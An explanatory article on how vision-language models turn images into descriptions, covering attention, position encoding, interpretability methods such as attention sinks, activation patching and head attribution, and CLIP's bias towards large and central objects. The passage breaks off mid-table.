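# How vision-language models select what to describe in an image: attention, order of mention and comparison with people

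## How a vision-language model turns an image into words

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes an image and text as input and writes text. People use these models to caption photographs, read documents and answer questions about pictures. The model receives the whole image at once but writes its description one word at a time, so the description has to mention things in some order and leave some of them out.

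In *Gaze Heads*, Gandikota and Bau (2026) showed a photograph full of objects to Qwen3-VL-8B, a model with about eight billion parameters from Alibaba's Qwen team. The model's list of objects began with a bicycle, a tractor, garbage and a canopy. When they confined part of its attention to one region of the same photograph, the list began with a tree, a house, a barn and a boat. The model could evidently produce those words from the picture, but none of them were among the first four in its original list. Why does the bicycle come first, and what happens to the objects that a description never mentions?

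A vision-language model's architecture partly determines how it turns an image into words, because it fixes which information can reach each word and when. The rest depends on what the model learned in training, which researchers can study only if they have access to the model's internals. Most of the evidence about those internals therefore comes from open-weight models of 2 to 32 billion parameters, which anyone can download. How far it applies to the largest commercial systems is unknown.

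### From pixels to image tokens

Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024), in *What's in the Image?*, describe the usual design as three parts in sequence: an image encoder, a connector (which they call an adapter) and a language backbone, a language model trained to write text before it was given any images.

The image encoder cuts the picture into small square patches and computes a vector, a list of numbers, for each. Wu, Kim and Akata (2026), in *From Drop-off to Recovery*, examined a set-up that cuts an image of 336 by 336 pixels into patches 14 pixels wide, which gives 24 rows of 24 patches, or 576 vectors. The encoder can use information from every patch when it computes each vector, so the vector for a patch of tyre may already hold information about the tractor around it. Du, Nian and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models*, warn that in their own experiments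 the vectors that overlap an object's bounding box can carry information from outside the box.

The connector, usually a small two-layer network, converts these vectors into the format that the language backbone uses for words. Its outputs, called image tokens, go alongside the text tokens, each of which stands for a word or part of one. LLaVA-1.5, an older open model used in many experiments, keeps one image token per patch. The Qwen models merge each two-by-two block of patches into one token. *Qwen2-VL* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an image of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 16 rows of 16 patches. Merging reduces these 256 patches to 64 image tokens, and two markers for the start and end of the image bring the total to 66.

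LLaVA-1.5 resizes every image to a fixed size, whereas Qwen2-VL and Qwen3-VL accept images at their own resolution, so a larger picture yields more tokens. Each token still covers many pixels. *ReLoop-UME* (2026) lists a patch width of 16 pixels for Qwen3-VL-2B. After merging, each image token covers a square of 32 by 32 pixels, so an object smaller than that has no token to itself.

Some models feed the image into the backbone more than once. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), Qwen3-VL takes features from three intermediate levels of its image encoder and adds them to the image tokens in the backbone's first three layers, a technique called DeepStack. Du and colleagues tested which entry affects the model's answers. In 64 photographs, they recoloured one object at a time from red to blue, fed the recoloured version into either the first entry or the later ones, and asked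 for the object's colour. In the original DeepStack model, using the recoloured version in the later entries changed 63% of answers, while using it in the first entry changed 5%. In Qwen3-VL-8B and 32B, the first entry changed 65 to 74% of answers and the later ones changed none.

Qwen's later entries still affect its answers. In a test with striped shapes, researchers gave the 32B model later features that showed the opposite stripe direction. This switched 20% of its answers when the first entry was sharp and 81% when it was mildly blurred. Two models with nominally the same design can rely on different parts of it to answer, so a finding about one may not apply to vision-language models in general.

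### Attention: how one token collects from others

The language backbone is a stack of layers. Each image or text token has a vector that passes through the stack, and each layer adds something to it. Researchers call this vector the residual stream. Course notes from the Bau Lab, a research group at Northeastern University, credit the idea to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues' *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). *Large Vision-Language Models Get Lost in Attention* (2026) applies the same view to models that take images.

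Each layer contains attention, which lets a token collect information from other tokens, and a feed-forward network, which works on each token separately. Any information from the image that influences a word must therefore pass through attention at some point.

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, gave the formula that most current models still use:

softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

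The layer computes three vectors from each token's residual stream: a query, a key and a value. It compares a token's query with each available key to determine how much of the corresponding value to pass to that token. For each comparison, the layer multiplies the query and key entry by entry, adds up the products and divides the sum by √d, where d is the number of entries in each vector. The result is a score. In Qwen3-VL-8B, d is 128, so a sum of about 22.6 becomes a score of 2. The softmax then raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which gives positive weights that sum to one.

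Suppose a text token has the following scores for four regions of the photograph, with one image token per region to keep the sum short:

| Region | Score | e to the power of the score | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | 2 | 7.39 | 0.61 |
| Tractor | 1 | 2.72 | 0.22 |
| Canopy | 0 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Tree | 0 | 1.00 | 0.08 |

The token then receives 0.61 times the bicycle's value vector, plus 0.22 times the tractor's, plus 0.08 times each of the other two. Because the weights sum to one, raising one lowers the others. If the tree's score rose from 0 to 3, its weight would rise to 0.64 and the bicycle's would fall to 0.24, although the bicycle's score had not changed. In a real model, a region covers many image tokens, and the weights on image and text tokens together sum to one. A large weight on a value vector close to zero adds almost nothing, which is one reason researchers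 dispute how far attention weights explain an output.

An attention head is a unit that computes its own queries, keys and values. Each layer runs several heads in parallel, combines their results and adds them to the residual stream. Qwen3-VL-8B has 36 layers of 32 heads, so it computes 1,152 sets of attention weights for each word it writes. One head may put most of its weight on the bicycle while another head in the same layer attends to the previous word. What the model attends to therefore depends on which heads are being considered.

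The image tokens also change as they pass through the model. Wu and colleagues trained simple classifiers to identify, from each image token, what kind of thing its patch shows. The classifiers did worse on the connector's output than on the encoder's, then improved over the early layers of the backbone. When the encoder was CLIP, which was trained to match images with captions, they eventually did better than they had on the encoder's output.

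### Position encoding and the causal mask

The formula does not depend on the order of the tokens. Shuffling them would only shuffle the weights to match, so a model needs a separate way to represent position. Vaswani and colleagues added a pattern of sine and cosine waves to each token's vector at the input. Most current models instead use rotary position encoding. As the *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026) explains, the layer rotates each query and key by an angle that grows with the token's position. Position then affects the score between a query and a key only through the distance between them.

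A single position number per token works for a line of text, but an image has rows and columns. Some models still number the image tokens row by row, as one long line. Qwen2-VL gives each token three position numbers, for time, height and width. In a text token, all three are equal. In an image, the time number stays constant while the other two follow the row and column. If three text tokens at positions 0, 1 and 2 come before an eight-by-eight grid of image tokens, the row and column numbers both run from 3 to 10, and the next text token gets position 11 (ignoring markers). With row-by-row numbering, it would get position 67. Qwen3-VL keeps the three numbers but spreads them evenly over the fast and slow rotations that encode position, because the older split had hurt performance on long videos. Such choices can also affect which object a model names first.

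The causal mask prevents each token from attending to later tokens in the sequence. The layer sets the scores for those tokens to minus infinity, and the softmax turns them into weights of exactly zero. Text models use the mask because they learn by predicting the next word and must not see it in advance. An image has no natural sequence, but a backbone with a causal mask needs one, so the image tokens enter in raster order, row by row from the top and left to right within each row. A token in the middle of the grid can therefore attend to its left-hand neighbour and every row above, but not to its right-hand neighbour or the patch below, even when the tokens carry row and column numbers.

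The first image token can't attend to any other image token, while the last can attend to all of them. Wu and colleagues measured the effect of this by training a LLaVA-type model twice, once with the usual mask and once with image tokens free to attend to each other. At the top-left patch, a classifier was 14.35 percentage points more accurate on the unmasked version. The gap shrank over later patches, so the disadvantage is mostly at the start of the sequence.

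The mask also prevents image tokens from using text that comes after them, as *Aligning What Vision-Language Models See and Perceive with Adaptive Information Flow* (2026) points out, and this matters more for the choice of what to describe. When the image precedes the question, the image tokens are the same whether the user asks about the tractor or the tree. The model can therefore select the tractor only in the text tokens, as they take in information from image tokens that were computed without the question.

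PaliGemma instead lets all tokens of the image and the prompt attend to each other. According to *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026), Gemma's backbone lets all tokens within the image attend to each other. The paper also describes a workaround for Qwen3-VL, showing the image twice so that every token of the second copy can attend to the whole first copy. In *DeepSeek-OCR 2* (2026), a model for reading documents, the encoder appends a series of learned tokens to the image patches. Each learned token can attend to the whole image and to the learned tokens before it. The backbone receives only the learned tokens, so its input follows a learned order instead of raster order.

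### One word at a time

After the last layer, the model uses the last token's residual stream to compute a score for every entry in its vocabulary. Another softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Under greedy decoding, which Gandikota and Bau used, the program picks the most probable entry; other settings draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities. The program adds the new token to the end of the sequence and repeats the computation for the next one. "Bicycle" comes first because it was the most probable entry at one step, and it then becomes part of the input for all the words after it.

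Kaduri and colleagues note that the internal representations of the image and the prompt don't change after the first step, because the causal mask keeps later tokens from influencing them. With 576 image tokens and a 20-token prompt, the first written token can draw on 596 tokens. The fiftieth can draw on the same 596 plus the 49 tokens written before it, for a total of 645.

A person describing the photograph would move their eyes from the bicycle to the tractor, whereas the model selects an object by giving it more weight. The tree is as available to the model at the fiftieth word as at the first. The image tokens are already fixed when the model writes, so naming the bicycle doesn't remove it from them. If the model keeps a record that it has already dealt with the bicycle, that record must be in the text tokens written after them.

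Hybrid models use full attention in only some of their layers. *ReLoop-UME* reports that Qwen3.5-2B uses it in six of its 24 backbone layers. The other 18 use linear attention, a variant that takes less compute and combines earlier tokens into a running summary. Individual image tokens are therefore available only in the six full-attention layers.

The distinction between weighting and sampling is older than these models. In *Show, Attend and Tell*, Xu, Ba and colleagues (2015) generated captions with a recurrent network, which carries a single memory state from word to word. For each word, the network computed one map of weights over the image, based on its memory state and therefore on the words already written. They trained two versions. "Hard" attention treated the weights as probabilities and sampled one location per word, which is closer to how the eye fixates on one place at a time.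 "Soft" attention took the weighted average of all locations, as current models do.

Captioners of this type still matter because some comparisons with human gaze use them, and one map per word is much easier to compare with a record of eye movements than 1,152 maps. They also differ in a way that bears on omission, because Xu and colleagues trained the soft version with a penalty that pushed every location to receive about the same total weight over the whole caption. The attention formula alone does not push the model to cover the whole picture.

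### Four meanings of "order"

Claims about the order in which a model processes an image can refer to four different things. An experiment by Gandikota and Bau helps distinguish them. They joined six comic-strip panels side by side into one wide image and asked Qwen3-VL-8B to describe each panel in turn.

In the strip, each row of image tokens runs through all six panels before the next row begins, so the order of the tokens in the input does not match the story. A model that described the panels from left to right would not be following its input sequence.

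A claim may also concern the order in which the model's layers use information while computing a single word. Gandikota and Bau could switch the answer from the first panel to the last by changing the residual stream, but only in layers 20 to 28 of the 36. Here "early" and "late" refer to a layer's depth in the stack, not to a position in the description.

In the heads that the two researchers singled out, attention stayed on the first panel while the model described it, then moved to the next panel within a few tokens of the text doing so. When they asked for the story in reverse, the same heads attended to the panels from last to first, even though the order of the image tokens hadn't changed.

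The order of mention is the order in which objects appear in the written description. It can differ from the order of attention, since the model can give weight to a region without naming what is there. It is the only one of the four that a reader can take directly from the text, so it is the only one available for a commercial model whose internals are not public.

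## Methods for tracing what a description rests on

Suppose a user shows a vision-language model a picture of a red square beside a blue circle and asks what colour the square is. The model answers "red", but the answer alone doesn't show how the model arrived at it. The model may have read the colour from the image tokens over the square, or from some other token, because the image encoder mixes information between patches. It may also have guessed, since "red" is a common answer to questions about colour.

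Researchers have several ways to find out what a description rests on. The weaker methods only record what happens inside the model, while the stronger ones change something and measure the effect on the description. However, a change can make the model work in a way it normally wouldn't.

### Attention maps

A raw attention map starts from the attention weights that one text token, usually the last before the answer, gives to the image tokens. Researchers average these weights over chosen heads and layers and lay them over the picture as a heatmap. A bright patch over the square would suggest that the model collected information there before it wrote "red".

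An attention map depends on which heads and layers go into the average. *SAGE* (2026) compares one model's maps for three prompts. In the early and final layers, attention fell on nearly the same regions whatever the prompt, and only in the middle layers did it change with the prompt. Hutchinson, Mehdaoui and Madhyastha (2026), in *Attention-Guided Saliency Maps for Interpreting Visualization Literacy in VLMs*, nevertheless average over every head and layer to study how models read charts. They report that their maps pass a deletion test, which removes the parts of the image that a map marks as important and measures how much the output changes.

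### Visual attention sinks

A more serious problem is that the brightest spot on a map may have nothing to do with the answer. In *See What You Are Told*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that LLaVA-1.5-7B gave high weights to a few image tokens, mostly in the background, that were unrelated to the word in question. These tokens, known as visual attention sinks, received high weights for both "knife" and "cup". In the picture of the two shapes, one could be a white patch in a corner that stays bright on the map when the question changes from the square to the circle.

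Text-only language models have sinks too. A head's attention weights must sum to one, even when no token holds information useful to that head. Much of the weight then goes to a token with little meaning, such as the marker that opens the sequence. That token's value vector is close to zero, so the weight has little effect on the head's output.

Kang and colleagues recognised visual sinks by a similarity to that opening marker. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, two entries of the marker's residual stream, numbers 1415 and 2533, are extremely large. The same two entries are large in the irrelevant image tokens, but not in the relevant ones. For a token with the vector x, the researchers computed

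φ(x) = max( |x[1415]|, |x[2533]| ) / RMS(x)

where RMS(x) is the root mean square of all the entries, a measure of their typical size. They counted a token as a sink if φ was at least 20. When they stopped text tokens from attending to the visual sinks, the model's performance hardly changed. Blocking the same number of random image tokens caused a large drop.

This test for sinks does not carry over to every model. Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, examined ten models from four families on questions about small objects in large photographs. They defined a visual sink by the attention it receives: at least 100 times an equal share of what the question gives to the image, at a place outside the object in question. Seven of the ten models had strong sinks. Of six measures for detecting them, only one worked in all seven, and it uses the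 direction of a token's key:

cosine = (k − m) · (t − m) / ( ‖k − m‖ ‖t − m‖ )

Here k is the image token's key, t is the key of the text sink and m is the average key of all the image tokens. A result of 1 means that k and t point the same way after m is subtracted. The median for sinks was between 0.95 and 1.00 in the models with full attention, while other image tokens stayed near 0.

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether this alignment causes the high weights. When they removed the text sink's direction from the keys of the visual sinks, the visual sinks' share of attention fell to zero. Removing a random direction had no effect. When they gave the text sink's key to eight random image tokens, those tokens received 91 to 97% of the attention within the image.

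The researchers could clean an attention map by editing a few keys. In the four full-attention models with strong sinks, the edit changed accuracy by at most three percentage points. The freed attention went to the text sink, and the object's weight stayed about the same. But the object often became the brightest place on the map because the image sinks no longer outranked it. For five of the ten models, the table gives sink strength and how often the most-attended image token lay on the object.

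| Model | Sinks per image | Sinks' share of image attention | Top token on object, before edit | Top token on object, after edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 3.9 | 66% | 0% | 47% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 1.5 | 24% | 0% | 72% |
| Pixtral-12B | 1.0 | 76% | 0% | 16% |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.4 | 2% | 59% | 59% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 4.4 | 63% | 1% | 0% |

A raw heatmap of Qwen3-VL-8B therefore highlights the wrong place even when the model answers correctly. Zhang and colleagues used the maps to choose a part of the image for the model to see again at higher resolution. The crop missed the object 78% of the time with the raw map and 10% of the time with the cleaned map.

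Gemma-4 is the exception because most of its layers attend only to nearby tokens. The question tokens therefore can't attend to the text sink, and a few image tokens act as sinks instead. These image tokens have value vectors of ordinary size, so they affect the output. Removing them changed it noticeably and did not make the map cleaner.

Researchers disagree about whether sinks are empty in other models. Luo, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *To Sink or Not to Sink*, studied image tokens whose vectors are already unusually long in the image encoder, typically three to five per image in LLaVA-1.5-7B. On average, each received 1.13% of the attention, against 0.15% for an ordinary image token. They passed tokens through the backbone without letting them exchange information and read off the most likely words. Across 300 pictures of cats, the long-vector tokens yielded "cat" far more often than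 other tokens. Models given only these tokens as visual input did well on questions about simple scenes as a whole, but they did better on questions about local detail without them.

*What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) reports instead that the backbone largely disregards tokens of this kind, and that its own sinks arise separately. The two InternVL models in the table share an image encoder but have different language models, and comparing them also points to the backbone. Part of the disagreement may be about definitions. The tokens that Luo and colleagues describe receive about seven times the weight of an ordinary token, while Zhang and colleagues require a hundred times. Some tokens with moderately high weights may well carry useful information, so deleting every bright background patch from a map would be a mistake.

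### Weighting attention by what it delivers

*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) proposes measuring the size of what a token delivers instead of its weight alone:

‖α f(x)‖

Here α is the weight, f(x) is the token's value vector after the head has converted it for the residual stream, and the bars denote the vector's length. Suppose a white patch has a weight of 0.60 and a converted vector of length 0.1, while the square has a weight of 0.10 and a converted vector of length 2. The patch is six times as bright as the square on a raw map, but on the value-weighted map the patch scores 0.06 and the square scores 0.20.

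This largely deals with the empty sinks. In the full-attention models that Zhang and colleagues edited, sinks received 29 to 77% of the attention within the image at the layer where they were strongest, but contributed only 3 to 16% of the length of the attention output.

However, a vector's length doesn't show what it encodes. The square's token could contribute a long vector that encodes the square's shape or position and leaves the score for "red" unchanged. Contributions from two tokens can also cancel out.

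### Heatmaps made by changing the image

Researchers can test whether a square of the image matters for the answer by blurring it and checking whether the answer changes. In *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?*, Xing, Kuo and colleagues (2025) turned this test into a systematic search that doesn't need attention weights.

The method first selects the words that depend on the image, because much of a sentence follows from grammar or from the question. For each word, it computes the log-probability given the real image and subtracts the log-probability given a fully blurred copy, with the preceding words held fixed. Suppose the model writes "The square is red". If "is" has a probability of 0.99 with the real image and 0.98 with the blurred one, the difference in log-probability is about 0.01. If "red" drops from 0.96 to 0.20, the difference is about 1.57,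 so the method keeps "red" and ignores "is". It always leaves out the answer's first token, which mainly affects sentence structure.

A program then searches for a region that makes the selected words as improbable as possible when it is blurred, and as probable as possible when it alone is restored in a blurred image. Penalties favour small, smooth regions. The output is a heatmap of the pixels that most affect the probability of the selected words.

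Xing and colleagues compared their heatmaps with those of Grad-CAM, an older method that uses gradients, on LLaVA-1.5-7B and a benchmark called MMVP. When they deleted pixels in order of importance, the new method scored 0.37 and Grad-CAM scored 0.68 (lower is better). When they restored the pixels in order, the scores were 0.81 and 0.44 (higher is better). The comparison is biased towards the new method because its search optimises almost the same quantities that the test measures.

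The blurred copy also helps detect guessing. Blurring the whole image lowered the probability of LLaVA-1.5's answer by less than 30% on about a quarter of the MMVP questions. If the probability of "red" also fell by less than 30%, there would be little reason to think that the word came from the square.

This kind of heatmap shows which pixels matter, but not how their information reaches the answer. Altering the image can also add new features that the model reacts to. For example, a blurred red square on white looks like a pink smudge, and the model may react to the smudge as well as to the missing square.

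### Reading internal vectors: the logit lens and linear probes

The logit lens turns a vector from an earlier layer, or the output of a single head, into a ranked list of words. It does this by applying the model's final step, which normally converts the residual stream into word scores. If "red" ranks near the top for an image token over the square, the token already holds the colour in a form close to the one the model uses for writing. The method's typical error is to miss information, since a token may hold the colour in a different form even when "red" does not rank high.

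A linear probe can find information in other forms because researchers train it for the purpose. They might collect a thousand images of squares in different colours, record the vector x of a token over each square at one layer, and fit an equation for each colour:

score = w · x + b

The weights w and the constant b are learned in training, and the probe's prediction is the colour with the highest score. If the probe predicts colour accurately on new images, the vectors at that layer contain information about the colour. The classifiers of Wu and colleagues used the same idea to track how well the content of a patch can be identified from its image token.

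A probe can find information that the model doesn't use. In an image of a blue circle and a square, for example, a probe could read "blue" perfectly from the circle's tokens, even though the model doesn't need it to name the colour of the square. A successful probe shows where the information is available, but researchers need an intervention to find out whether the model uses it.

### Cutting a path: attention knockout

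Attention knockout prevents chosen tokens from attending to certain other tokens. Researchers set the attention scores for those pairs to minus infinity, as the causal mask does for later tokens. The remaining weights grow so that they still sum to one.

Suppose that in one attention head, the last text token places 0.5 of its attention weight on earlier text, 0.3 on the square and 0.2 on the rest of the image. If researchers block attention to the square, the weight on the text rises to 0.71 and the weight on the rest of the image rises to 0.29. They repeat this in every head and layer they want to test, then check whether the model still answers "red".

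If the answer becomes wrong, the last token probably needed its direct path to the square. But the renormalisation also changed the influence of every other token, which could have contributed to the error. If the answer stays correct, either the path was irrelevant or the model had another way to get the colour.

### Replacing a state: activation patching

Activation patching tests whether a particular internal state determines the answer. It uses two images that differ only in the property of interest, such as one with a red square and one with a green square. Researchers run the model on the green square and save its internal vectors. They then run it on the red square and, at one layer, replace the vectors of chosen tokens with the saved ones. The rest of the computation proceeds as usual. If the model now answers "green", the vectors at those tokens carry the colour information that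 the answer depends on.

The causal mediation score measures how far the answer shifts:

s = (M(c\*)[a\*] − M(c\*)[a]) − (M(c)[a\*] − M(c)[a])

M(c)[a] is the score the model gives to the original answer, "red", in the ordinary run c. The patched run is c\*, and a\* is the answer the patch should produce, "green". Suppose "red" scores 12 and "green" scores 7 in the ordinary run, so "green" is 5 behind. If "red" scores 8 and "green" scores 11 in the patched run, "green" is 3 ahead. The mediation score is the change between the two runs, 3 − (−5) = 8. A score near zero means the patch did not move the answer towards "green".

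In *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026) use probabilities instead. Their restoration score divides the rise in the probability of "green" after the patch by the rise from showing the green square itself. If "green" has a probability of 0.01 for the red square, 0.93 for the green square and 0.47 after the patch, the score is 0.46 / 0.92, or one half. They use only image pairs for which the model answers correctly on both images.

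By repeating the patch at each layer, researchers can follow the colour through the model. If patching the image tokens works at layer 5 but not at layer 30, the model has moved the colour to other tokens by layer 30. However, a patch can only test what differs between the two images. If they differ only in the square's colour, the patch provides no evidence about how the model found the square.

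### What the causal tests can miss

In the same study, Salazar and colleagues showed why knockout and patching can lead to different conclusions. When asked to name objects in photographs, Qwen3-VL-4B normally read the object directly from the image tokens, but could get it from the text tokens when that path was cut. Blocking the last token from attending to the image therefore did not lower accuracy, so knockout alone could not show that the model normally used the direct path. Patching did show this. When they replaced the vectors of the question's tokens in every layer with those from another image, 97% of the answers still matched the image tokens.

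Knockout therefore measures the damage from losing a path, and a lack of damage doesn't show that the model normally ignores that path. Patching comes closer to measuring normal use, but the patched state may be one the model never reaches on its own. In the example with the shapes, the image tokens could encode a green square while the text tokens still contain information from the red one, a combination no real image would produce.

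The choice of replacement also matters. Salazar and colleagues also gave the model a picture of random noise and inserted question tokens from a run on the real photograph. The model then named the object correctly in 82% of cases, even though text tokens had almost no influence when the model could also draw on a clear image. A test with a corrupted image can therefore activate a route that the model rarely uses when the image is clear.

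### Head attribution

Backup routes also make it hard to identify which attention heads matter. In *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) asked ten models with 1 to 13 billion parameters to name the main object in a photograph in one word. They used 200 photographs whose main objects the models had named correctly.

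They first disabled one attention head at a time by replacing its image information with an average, because setting it to zero could create an unnatural state. The answer's score barely changed. In 80% of cases in LLaVA-1.5-7B, no head accounted for more than 5% of the difference, because many heads carried the information together.

Suppose two heads can both deliver "red", and either is enough. Removing one changes nothing, so testing them individually would suggest that neither matters. Kim and colleagues instead disabled many different groups of heads, recorded the answer's score each time and fitted a linear equation to the results:

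predicted score = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + b

Each x is 1 if the head is working and 0 if it is disabled, and θ is the head's estimated contribution. With the two heads in the example, the score is 0 when both are disabled and 1 in the other three cases. The best fit credits both heads, giving each a contribution of 0.5, although it predicts a score of 1.25 rather than 1 when both are working.

For every model, the fitted equation explained more than 77% of the variation in the score on average. The researchers checked the ranking by starting with all heads disabled and switching them on in order of contribution. Recovering 80% of the answer's score took fewer heads in this order than when heads were ranked by attention weight or by the effect of removing each one alone. The researchers had to disable many more heads to bring the score below 20% than they had to switch on to recover the answer.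 The gap grew with model size, which suggests that larger models have more redundancy.

An attention head's contribution did not correlate significantly with how strongly it attended to the image. In the LLaVA models, some heads in early layers attended strongly to the image but contributed little. The important heads were mostly in the middle and later layers, and they tended to be similar for images of similar objects.

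The same method gave more support to attention weights when it was applied to image tokens instead of heads. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, a token's weight and its contribution had a correlation of 0.70. Only some of the tokens over the object contributed, along with a few in the background. If colour works the same way, "red" could depend on a few patches in the square and perhaps one in the white area. However, the study covers only naming a main object, and the method takes a lot of compute because it requires running the model many times.

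### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers debated whether attention weights explain a model's answer years before they tested vision-language models. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied recurrent networks that classify text or answer questions about it. They reasoned that if attention explains a prediction, it should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction.

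Attention did not reliably match other measures of a word's importance, and changing the attention weights did not reliably change the prediction. For film reviews, the average rank correlation between attention and a gradient-based measure was about 0.37. In one negative review, the network put much of its attention weight on the word "waste", but the researchers found other weights that emphasised "was" and gave practically the same prediction. The correlation was higher, about 0.65 on the same reviews, for simpler networks that don't mix information between words. This mixing matters for images too, because an image encoder also mixes information before the backbone attends to it.

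In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted the evidence on correlation but objected to the test with substitute weights, because Jain and Wallace had altered the weights separately for each text without training a model that would produce them. They also argued that even if other weights give the same prediction, the original ones may still be one valid explanation among several.

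Wiegreffe and Pinter also found that some of the tasks hardly needed attention. On a news dataset, a network with equal weights for all words scored 0.960, against 0.964 with learned weights. To test whether the learned weights contain useful information, they transferred the weights to a simpler network that sees each word separately. On film reviews, this network scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with weights trained to differ from the originals. On one medical dataset, though, the weights trained to differ did as well as the originals.

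Later work distinguished plausible explanations from faithful ones. As *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) describes, an explanation is plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it reflects what the model did. A bright patch over the red square is highly plausible, whether or not the model used the square. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) notes that both sides of the original dispute relied mainly on experiments, and the answer depended heavily on which models and tasks they tested.

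Causal tests on open vision-language models of up to 13 billion parameters have since shown that a high attention weight does not prove that a token affected the answer. Researchers removed the most-attended image tokens from several models with little effect. Zhang and colleagues raised the weight on the right object by up to 2.6 times without improving accuracy. But the weights are not arbitrary, as the correlation of 0.70 for image tokens shows, so a cleaned, value-weighted map is a reasonable way to decide which tokens to test. Better evidence that "red" came from the square would be a patch that replaces the square's tokens with those of a green square and changes the answer to "green".

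## What the image encoder makes prominent

A vision-language model describes an image using the vectors that its image encoder computes, and the encoder represents some parts of a picture better than others. Suppose a photograph shows a large table in the middle and a small dog near the edge. If the vectors contain little information about the dog, the model may mention it late or never, whatever the language backbone does afterwards. How well the vectors represent an object depends partly on how the encoder was trained.

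### What training on captions rewards

LLaVA-1.5 and many other vision-language models use the image encoder of CLIP, a system that OpenAI trained to match images with captions. This training, called contrastive training, adjusts CLIP's image and text encoders so that each image's vector is more similar to the vector of its own caption than to those of the other captions in the same batch. The image vector is a single summary of the whole picture. In the original design, it comes from an extra token that collects information from the patches through attention.

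Lavoie, Mahmoud and colleagues (2026), in *CLIP Is Shortsighted*, give the quantity that training minimises over a batch of N pairs:

loss = −(1/N) Σᵢ log [ exp(sim(aᵢ, bᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sim(aᵢ, bⱼ)/τ) ]

Here aᵢ is the vector of image i, bⱼ is the vector of caption j, sim is their similarity and τ is a constant that sharpens the differences. Suppose the photograph's caption is "a wooden table", and the batch contains two other captions, about a bus and a beach. If the similarities are 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 and τ is 0.1, the exponentials are 20.1, 2.7 and 2.7. The right caption makes up 0.79 of the total, so the loss is 0.24. Encoding the dog would not lower this loss, because the caption doesn't mention a dog.

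Training may not reward the encoders for representing everything a caption mentions. In *CLIP Under the Microscope*, Abbasi, Nazari and colleagues (2025) prove this for an idealised case in which a caption's content consists of a very large number of independent features. If both encoders drop the same few features, matching pairs still have a similarity of 1 and unrelated pairs still have a similarity near zero, so the loss is the same. Two real captions may differ only in whether there is a dog, but dropping that feature raises the loss only when such similar captions appear in the same batch.

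*Interpreting the structure of multi-object representations in vision encoders* (2024) offers some evidence that objects outside the caption get a weaker encoding. Probes on the summary vector identified every object that a model's caption mentioned and 87% of those it left out. The direction of cause is uncertain, since a caption may omit an object because it is hard to see.

### Large objects and typical objects

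To measure the effect of size, Abbasi and colleagues rendered about 190,000 images, each showing two to five everyday objects, one much larger than the rest. They varied the large object's position to rule out an effect of location, according to the supplement to *CLIP Under the Microscope*. They compared each image's summary vector with those of single-object pictures and recorded which object's vector was closest.

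In images of four objects, the large one came closest in 60 to 87% of cases across seven CLIP-type encoders. If size had no effect, the figure would be 25%. In photographs from COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes, the largest object came closest in 37 to 44% of cases.

Small objects were represented weakly but could still be detected. When an image contained one large and one small object, simple classifiers identified the large one more than 99% of the time and the small one 26 to 42% of the time. Random guessing among the 72 kinds of object would be right about 1.4% of the time.

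Abbasi and colleagues attribute the effect to the number of patches an object covers. If the table covers 60 patches and the dog covers six, the table contributes ten times as much even when the summary token gives every patch the same weight. In 8,000 images, each with one large and two small objects, the large object received more of the summary token's attention in total.

Typical objects may have an advantage too. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting Vision-Language Models from Iconic to Inclusive for Multi-Label Recognition Without Labels*, tested whether CLIP could recognise 80 kinds of object in COCO photographs. CLIP scored 36.9% on mean average precision, which measures how well a model ranks pictures that contain an object above those that don't. The team had expected 65.8%, based on CLIP's accuracy at naming one object per picture. They conclude that CLIP concentrates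 on the most iconic object and treats the rest as context.

Part of the shortfall arises because CLIP's scores for the 80 names pass through a softmax, so a high score for "table" lowers the score for "dog" even when both are present. The most iconic object in a photograph is often also large and central, and the analysis does not separate these properties.

Crowded images are harder still for the encoder. *Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) reports that when an image contains more than six to eight objects, its summary vector is no closer to the objects' names than the vector of a random-noise image is. Yet in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025), linear probes recovered the attributes of individual objects 90% of the time in scenes with two objects and about 60% of the time in crowded scenes, which is well above chance. So a summary vector can hold information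 about an object without being close to the object's name.

### Objects away from the centre

The dog in the example is also off-centre. Chew, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?*, studied 418 photographs of an object on, under or beside a table, chair or armchair. They treated the object as central in the 105 photographs where it was on the furniture and as off-centre in the other 313. For each photograph, each of 17 CLIP-type models chose one of four captions: the object, the furniture, both together (the right answer) or a distractor.

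All 17 models did worse on the off-centre photographs, by 17.5 to 56 percentage points. But an object beside a chair may differ from one on a table in size and surroundings as well as position. So in a second test, Chew and colleagues pasted a picture of a single object, at a fixed size, into the central cell or the outer ring of a seven-by-seven grid with a textured background. The table gives accuracy on the photographs in per cent, and the gap for both tests in percentage points. The grid results are for the smallest of three object sizes.

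| Model | Photographs, centre | Photographs, off-centre | Gap | Gap in the grid test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP, smaller (B/32) | 62.9 | 31.9 | 31.0 | 3.4 |
| OpenAI CLIP, larger (L/14) | 94.2 | 76.7 | 17.5 | 4.5 |
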